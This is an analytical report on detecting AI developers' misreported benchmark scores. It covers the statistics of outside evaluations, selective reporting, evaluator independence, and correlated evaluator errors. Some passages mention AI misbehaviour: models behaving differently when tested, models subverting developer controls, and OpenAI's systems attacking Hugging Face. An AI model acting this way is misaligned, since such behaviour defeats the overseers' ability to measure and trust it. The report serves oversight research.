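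Comparing answers question by question lowers this floor. The standard errors in Epoch's table combine two kinds of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise, which comes from using a limited set of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. If the developer and the outsider use the same 198 questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores equally, so data noise cancels out of the gap and only prediction noise remains. The paper finds that pairing answers can reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

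The size of the benefit depends on c, the share of the squared standard error that comes from the questions. The gap has a standard error of s√((1 − c)(1 + 1/M)). In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. If evaluators average eight runs of each question, c is 0.8. Epoch describes 8 to 32 runs as usual for GPQA Diamond, so 0.8 is a realistic value.

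| Outside evaluations (M) | Developer's figure exact | Developer's figure equally noisy | Equally noisy, same questions (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

The table gives the smallest misreport, in points, that M outside evaluations can detect with 80% power. One outside evaluation on the developer's questions can detect a smaller misreport than any number of evaluations on other questions. The developer can lower the remaining floor of 3.5 points by averaging more runs before it publishes.

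Epoch's score for Maverick was 67% on 198 questions, and its standard error of 2.8 points comes mostly from the choice of questions. If Epoch averaged eight runs, prediction noise added only about 0.7 points. Meta's score is 2.8 points higher. If Meta also averaged eight runs, that gap has a standard error of about 1 point and is statistically significant. If Meta ran the test only once, the standard error is about 2 points and the gap is still not significant. Even a significant gap might only mean that Epoch and Meta used slightly different prompts.

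Ideally the developer publishes its answer to every question, so that outsiders can calculate the standard error of the gap directly. Otherwise, outsiders can measure prediction noise by repeating their own test, but they still need to know which questions the developer used and how many runs it averaged.

Miller is mainly concerned with comparing two different models, where pairing helps less because different questions are hard for each model. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, answering each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both numbers are a little too high because of an arithmetic error, and the formula gives 12.9 and 6.8.

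### More questions, more runs or more evaluators

Someone checking a claim on a limited budget can add questions, runs or evaluators. More questions reduce data noise, and more runs of the same questions reduce prediction noise. Neither affects the variation between evaluators, which only more evaluators can average out.

With 198 of Miller's evenly spread questions and one run, data noise contributes 2.1 points to the standard error and prediction noise contributes 2.9. Suppose variation between evaluators contributes 3 points, which is small compared with the harness effects on SWE-bench Verified. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total standard error of one evaluation is about 4.7 points. The table compares four ways of collecting ten times as many answers, treating the developer's figure as exact.

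| Plan | Total error | Smallest misreport detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, 198 questions, one run | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| One evaluator, ten runs | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| One evaluator, 1,980 questions | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Ten evaluators, the same 198 questions | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Ten evaluators, 198 different questions each | 1.5 | 4.1 |

A single evaluator with unlimited questions and runs would still have an error of 3 points and could not reliably detect a misreport smaller than 8.4 points. The ranking of the last two plans depends on what the developer claims. If it claims only a score on those 198 questions, data noise doesn't matter, because the difficulty of those questions is part of the claim. If it claims a general ability in science, ten evaluators who use the same questions all share the error that comes from that choice of questions.

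Variation between evaluators also raises the earlier counts. With a standard error of 2.8 points and another 3 points from variation between evaluators, detecting a 5-point misreport takes six outside evaluations instead of three, and detecting a 3-point misreport takes 15 instead of seven. The developer's set-up varies too, so the floor rises from 7.8 to 11.5 points unless the outside evaluators know the set-up the developer used.

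If the developer discloses its harness and settings, outsiders can copy them and remove much of this variation. The published number is then easier to check, but any fault in the developer's harness will affect every evaluation. A sensible compromise is for one outsider to copy the developer's set-up and the others to use their own.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time, but the setting changes the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to measure. It can also increase the part of the variance that repeated runs can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, it removes prediction noise but triples that part.

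### Missed misreports and false accusations

An evaluator who flags smaller gaps will miss fewer misreports but accuse more honest developers. The 5% threshold is only a convention, and a body that can fine a company might well want a stricter one. The next table shows what a stricter threshold requires, assuming a standard error of 2.8 points, 80% power and an exact figure from the developer.

| True claims flagged | Smallest misreport one evaluation detects | Evaluations for a 5-point misreport | Evaluations for a 3-point misreport |
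|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 10.2 | 5 | 12 |

At 80% power, one misreport in five goes undetected. Raising power to 95% while still wrongly flagging 5% of true claims takes five evaluations for a 5-point misreport and 12 for a 3-point one.

Even if an evaluator flags only 5% of true claims, the share of flagged claims that are true can be much higher than 5%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 published claims are misreports, each large enough to detect with 80% power. The evaluator flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 true claims, so more than a third of the flagged claims are true. If the evaluator instead flags only 0.5% of true claims, and adds enough evaluations to keep the power at 80%, about one flagged claim in twenty is true. Nobody knows how common misreports are, but the rarer they are, the more likely it is that a claim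 flagged because of a single significant gap is true.

Checking many claims at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten claims are all true and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of flagging at least one is 40%. For the eight models in Epoch's comparison the chance was 34%, so a single significant gap would have been weak evidence against the developer concerned. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of claims. To keep the overall rate at 5% across ten claims, the evaluator tests each at 0.5%, the last row of the table. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing evaluation results, can correct for multiple comparisons and calculate the number of questions needed.

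The correction works only if the evaluator counts every claim checked, including those that held up. An evaluator who checks fifty scores and publishes only the one alarming gap makes the same mistake as a developer who runs fifty tests and publishes only the best result.

Using too small a standard error also leads to false accusations. Suppose outsiders treat the developer's figure as exact when it is as noisy as each of their own. With one outside evaluation, they will flag 17% of true claims instead of 5%. With seven, they will flag 49%. The share rises because extra evaluations make the outsiders' average more precise, which shrinks the threshold for flagging a claim, while the developer's own error stays as large as before.

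Related questions can have the same effect. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several wrong together. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was about three times the one that assumes the questions are independent. If an evaluator with a fresh set of passages used the smaller standard error, about half of all true claims would look like misreports. The *evalci* library avoids this by resampling whole groups of related questions, and does the same with repeated answers to one question.

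### Reporting the best of many runs

So far the developer's error has been as likely to lower its score as to raise it, but a developer that runs many tests and publishes only the best result will tend to overstate its score. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants of a model, the number that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta before Llama 4. Each score is the true value plus a chance error with standard error s. The average of the 27 scores will be close to the true value, but the highest will typically be about 2s above it. This inflation grows slowly with the number of variants tested, from about 0.85s for three to 1.5s for ten and 2.2s for fifty.

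With a standard error of 2.8 points, the best of 27 scores is inflated by about 5.6 points on average. If evaluators treat the developer's figure as exact, one outside evaluation would flag the inflation about half the time, and two would flag it about three times in four.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this effect by comparing two systems with the same true performance but different numbers of attempts. The paper says such a comparison partly measures "who searched harder". Reporting the best attempt inflated a system's score by 1.5 points after three attempts and by 4.0 points after fifty. The two increases are in almost exactly the ratio the theory predicts, and they imply an increase of about 3.6 points after 27 attempts.

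The dispute over LMArena is about how large s is. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had margins of error of about 20 rating points, which correspond to a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies, each with as many votes as those two, would therefore gain about 20 points by luck, or about five places in the part of the leaderboard where the two copies landed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for fifty variants with 3,000 votes each. That gain would be expected if the standard error were about 5 points, which is plausible because more votes make each rating more precise.

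Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in the summary and about 50 for twenty in the main text. A 50-point gain from twenty variants would require scores with a typical spread of 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten would require a spread of 65. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily. Either spread is too wide to come from voting noise alone, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between variants.

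LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that such differences are harmless because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right if the developer releases the winning variant. The 38-point gap between two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, suggests that real differences can matter more than luck, and a developer that picks the better version has improved its product. But if the developer releases a different version, as Meta did with Maverick, the whole advantage is misreported as belonging to the released version.

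A developer can easily remove luck from its reported score by choosing its best variant on one set of data and reporting that variant's score on another. LMArena's preliminary ratings work similarly, with a planned minimum of 2,000 new votes for any developer that tested more than ten variants at once. An outside evaluation also supplies new data, but it removes luck only if the result is published whether or not it is favorable. A developer that commissions ten outside evaluations and publishes only the most flattering one gains about 1.5 standard errors, the same as if it had run the tests itself.

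## Choosing evaluators who do not depend on the developer

A developer that publishes only the best of ten commissioned evaluations misleads readers even if every evaluator was honest. Its control over which reports appear raises f, the limit on false results, because f has to cover every result that a single party can influence.

Suppose a developer reports a false value and four outside evaluators test the claim. If the developer persuades two of them to report the same value, the false value wins a majority vote, but the other two evaluators still contradict it in public. If the developer can also veto those two reports, only the three false results appear. A result that the developer can veto will be published only if it doesn't contradict the claim, so it doesn't help detect misreporting.

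### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that wants more work from a developer has a reason to make judgement calls in the developer's favour. It can allow extra retries or accept borderline answers without fabricating scores. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accordingly says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

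Some evaluators refuse fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is funded by donations, but developers give it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support ties METR to developers less than a fee would, but METR would still lose something if a developer withdrew it. Readers can check whether an evaluation states who paid for the staff, computing and travel, and treat a missing statement as a warning.

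A developer can get a inflated score by choosing the evaluator, even if every candidate is honest and unpaid. The earlier examples assumed that differences in set-up typically move an honest evaluator's score by 3 points. If a developer knows from past reports how ten candidates tend to score, and picks the most generous, the result will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Repeating the test won't expose this. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, which experts called a concern in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An outsider can check whether the developer held an open call, whether it keeps rehiring the same evaluator, and whether that evaluator has ever published something a client disliked.

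### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor payment and selection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private environmental auditors. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

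In the treatment group, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

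Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But arithmetic suggests that repeat checks are powerful. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the regulator repeats a random fifth of all readings, the chance that it repeats at least one of the ten is 89%. If each repeat has only an 80% chance of exposing a false reading, the chance of catching the auditor is still about 82%. A few extra evaluations can therefore deter false reporting in a much larger number, as long as nobody knows in advance which results the checkers will repeat.

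Much of this approach also applies to AI models that anyone can use. A public body could collect a levy from developers, choose evaluators at random, and rerun the evaluations behind a random fifth of published scores. It would have an advantage over Gujarat's inspectors because a downloaded model stays the same, while smoke changes from day to day.

Other parts of the Gujarat scheme are harder to apply to AI models. Gujarat's regulator had legal power over the plants and plenty of auditors to choose from, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models before release, and developers give them access voluntarily. Pollution auditors also use standard instruments to measure against a numerical limit, while two honest evaluators of an AI model can easily differ by 5 points. Paying evaluators for agreement with a repeat check would therefore partly reward them for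 copying the checker's set-up. Choosing evaluators at random also doesn't help if the developer still decides what they may see.

### FrontierMath and who owns the test

A developer can also influence results through the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It reported that no leading model solved more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

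Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have insisted on telling them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

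Epoch tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's score came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, so their standard errors were about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, too large to be due to chance.

But it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, reported that the released o3 was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. As with Maverick, the 25% became misleading when readers applied it to the released model.

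Training on the problems would have been much harder to catch, because it would have raised the model's score for everyone who tested it on them, including Epoch. Ten evaluators would have agreed on the same inflated score. Funding from a developer doesn't have to create this risk. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*, Anthropic offered to fund outsiders who build benchmarks, and such a benchmark avoids the risk if the developer never sees the problems.

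Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised the other solutions should score worse on these. But 50 problems are too few to detect modest inflation reliably. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, comparing its scores on 50 held-out and 250 other problems has an 80% chance of detecting inflation only when the inflation reaches about 19 percentage points. OpenAI would also receive the text of the held-out problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. Outsiders can check for this tie by asking who owns the questions, who has seen the answers, and whether the owner has published separate scores for the held-out part.

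### Access and the right to redact

For unreleased models, the developer decides who can evaluate them. Evaluators know that it may not renew their access after a critical report. Even government testers depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the US and UK institutes as voluntary. Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. The US institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, first judged them useless to attackers, and then combined them into an attack that worked about half the time.

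A developer's right to edit the report matters as much as access. The developer can redact numbers that readers need to repeat a calculation, or delay a report that contradicts its claims until most customers have chosen a model. One contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

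Ten days later Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

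OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced assessments by four organisations, each on its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will run two assessments, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will monitor training runs. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

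| Evaluator and developer | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to | Redaction of confidential material; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
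| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the evaluators and any extra access | Redaction of non-public material; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is more serious for detection because the public will never learn of a misreport that concerns only such a model. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays it no fee. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

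Critics compared these arrangements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of the investigation's scope.

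The most useful safeguard for readers is the evaluator's right to describe its own constraints, because without that description readers can't tell what was removed from a report. Transluce will list the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of an earlier review of Anthropic, along with the differences between them. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato publicly listed the three kinds of material METR had removed and said that none affected its conclusions.

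### What a private source revealed about Anthropic

A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before the October arrangement, shows what one evaluator with deep access can and can't establish. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

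The public sentence was technically consistent with 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower number. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. One outside evaluator was enough to find the discrepancy, but evaluators limited to the public report could not have found it, however many there were.

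METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others develop AI faster. That is a legitimate reason, but a company with something to hide could also give it. A second evaluator with the same private access could tell the public whether METR had interpreted the evidence fairly, without revealing any of it.

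### When only agreeable results appear

An evaluator can suppress its own results too. It may worry about losing access, or assume that a score far from the developer's must be a mistake and quietly drop it. Suppose a developer claims a refusal rate of 85% when the true rate is 80%, and ten honest evaluators get these scores:

75, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83, 85

Suppose a developer claims a score of 85, and ten independent evaluations average 80. If each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.9, so the 5-point gap is overwhelming evidence of a misreport. But suppose evaluators publish only scores within 3 points of the claim. Readers then see only 82, 83 and 85, which average 83.3. That is 1.7 points below the claim, about one standard error for an average of three, so the claim appears to have passed three independent checks.

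Recruiting more evaluators doesn't fix this. If a thousand evaluators had the same habit, about 235 would publish, and their average would be near 83.6. Readers would be very confident that the developer had overstated its score by 1.4 points, when the actual overstatement was 5.

If evaluators publicly register each test before running it, readers can count the tests that were started as well as those that were reported. If ten were started and only three have published results, readers can consider that the seven missing results may contradict the developer's claim. A developer could help by listing every outside evaluation it has commissioned, including unfinished ones.

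### A few insiders or many outsiders

Deep access is expensive, and developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, developers have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In practice, the choice is therefore often between a few evaluators with deep access and many who see only the released model.

The argument for using a few insiders is that only they can test some claims, as the August report shows. The main argument against relying on them is that there is too much material for them to review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up. His view has some support from the investigation after OpenAI's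 systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Three outside researchers had six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people.

Evaluators may also become less independent the longer they stay with a developer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in banks, and bank supervisors worry that examiners who stay too long start to see things the bank's way. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that a US government watchdog has again criticised the federal deposit insurer for not requiring its case managers to rotate. Rotating AI evaluators would be harder because so few people can do the work. METR already has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the public may get one organisation's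 judgement about two companies.

When the claim is a score on a released model, many outside evaluators work better than a few with deep access. They can use different funding, tests and software, and a developer can't easily influence all of them. Deep access also doesn't remove the variation between evaluators. Competitors can be evaluators too, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. A competitor has little reason to repeat a developer's flattering score, so the two are less likely to report the same false result, though both might gain from making the industry look safe.

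A sensible division would have evaluators with inside access check the claims that only they can check, with at least two organisations checking each important claim. A larger and more varied group of outside evaluators would check benchmark scores.

### How many outside evaluations models receive

Current practice falls well short of this. In *The novelty exposed*, eight of 40 technical reports mentioned any third-party evaluation. This count is only a rough guide, because language models did the coding and no human has checked it, although the two main coders agreed fairly well on this item. The sample also leaves out models with no linked paper, which are probably the least examined. On the other hand, the count includes only evaluations mentioned in the reports, so it misses tests that outsiders ran after release.

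The best-known models get more attention, but different evaluators usually examine different things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers (the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) and said that assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other areas. If five evaluators divide five risks between them, each claim has only one outside evaluation, so M is 1 rather than 5, which is too few to identify a false result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, which makes the companies easier to compare but still provides only one outside evaluation of each.

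Developers don't promise much more in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and independent oversight was largely absent. A company may do more than its policy promises. But Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. This gives a written promise of outside evaluation some force, though it may also discourage companies from making one.

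Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early and open search finds no qualified evaluator. After release, signatories should also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code doesn't specify what number is adequate. Before release, one outside evaluator for each risk would probably satisfy the Code.

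## Measuring shared errors and recalculating the number

Evaluators can make the same mistake even if they take no money from the developer and access the model in different ways. The earlier calculations, in which three outside evaluations could detect a 5-point misreport and seven could detect a 3-point one, assumed that each evaluator's errors were independent. When evaluators share errors, more evaluations are needed to detect a misreport, and some misreports can't be detected with any number of evaluations.

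### Why unconnected evaluators make the same mistakes

A common cause is one fault that makes several evaluations wrong together. It may lie in the questions, the harness or the scoring software, as in the earlier examples, or in the answer key. If the key is wrong about one question, every evaluator who uses it will mark the correct answer as a mistake. Many evaluators also use an AI model to grade written answers, so those who choose the same model share its grading errors.

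The tested model can itself be a common cause of error. If it behaves differently during tests, all evaluators who run similar tests will measure the same unrepresentative behaviour, and adding more similar evaluations will not remove the error.

People who share nothing except the task sometimes still go wrong in the same place. The best-known demonstration comes from programming. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote among the versions, which works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

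Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

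About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Versions could also fail together without containing the same fault. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that these failures were linked by what the programs had to compute for a particular input, not by the faulty lines.

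Knight and Leveson's critics, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, argued that a more disciplined process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested whether their own programs failed independently, and that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had since also found that failures were not independent. This is a good answer, though each experiment used only one specification, and other tasks may produce fewer shared failures.

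Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI coding agents the same specification, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Among the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

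Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because two or more of their members were wrong together. Extra evaluators likewise correct the errors that one evaluator makes alone, but not the errors that evaluators share.

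### The effective number of evaluations

Let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. It is 0 when one evaluator's error gives no information about another's, and 1 when all of them make the same error.

Suppose that N evaluations each have a standard error of s. We can split each squared error into a shared part, ρs², and a separate part, (1 − ρ)s². Averaging the N results divides the separate part by N but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the squared standard error of the average is

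ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/N

The average of n fully independent evaluations would have a squared standard error of s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of evaluations, which is how many fully independent evaluations would carry the same information:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.2, ten evaluations are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five.

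In the earlier comparison of testing plans, ten evaluators all used the same 198 questions. If the developer's claim is about science in general, sharing the questions gives their errors a correlation of about 0.2, so the ten evaluators provide only as much information as about 3.6 independent ones.

Because ρ is an average, it can hide a cluster of evaluators that share errors. Suppose that three of five evaluators use the same faulty harness and always make identical errors, while the other two are fully independent. Three of the ten possible pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so ρ is 0.3 and the five evaluations are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. A reader who knows about the harness can keep only one of the three results that used it, leaving three independent evaluations. Their average is more informative than the average of all five, which counts the shared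 error three times.

### Nine AI judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the source of the earlier case in which nine AI judges provided about as much information as two. Kohli had nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The models came from seven families. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

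| Dataset | Average correlation (ρ) | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy expected if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. Their majority vote was right on 72.0%, practically the same as the best judge alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average.

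Some items are harder than others, which would make even independent judges fail together more often. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and simulated independent votes within each. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels.

Kohli then tried to close the gap by combining the votes differently, though no weighting can recover the right answer when every judge gives a wrong one. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised MNLI accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though this method learns the weights from items with known answers. Dawid–Skene, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, lowered MNLI accuracy to 70.7% but closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, the best result for any stable method on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on a fourth test but did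 worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

Adding more judges wouldn't have helped much. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average and nine to 2.18, and at a correlation of 0.391 no number of judges could exceed 2.56. Removing a judge often improved the panel. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o. Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the options or the temperature made almost no difference to the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

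The study's main weakness is its standard of correctness. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, and 36 of the 51 universal failures were in the most disputed third. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli measured AI judges grading items, not institutions evaluating models. Two institutions' errors may be less correlated than those of two language models if the institutions choose different tests and graders, or more correlated if they download the same questions and harness. The value of 0.391 therefore only illustrates how correlation can affect the number of evaluations needed.

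### Recalculating the number of outside evaluations

With a standard error of 2.8 points and an exact figure from the developer, detecting a 5-point misreport with 80% power takes the equivalent of 2.5 independent evaluations, and detecting a 3-point misreport takes 6.8. When errors are correlated, the effective number has to reach those values. Writing n for the number of independent evaluations required, we can solve the formula for the number of actual ones:

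M = n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ)

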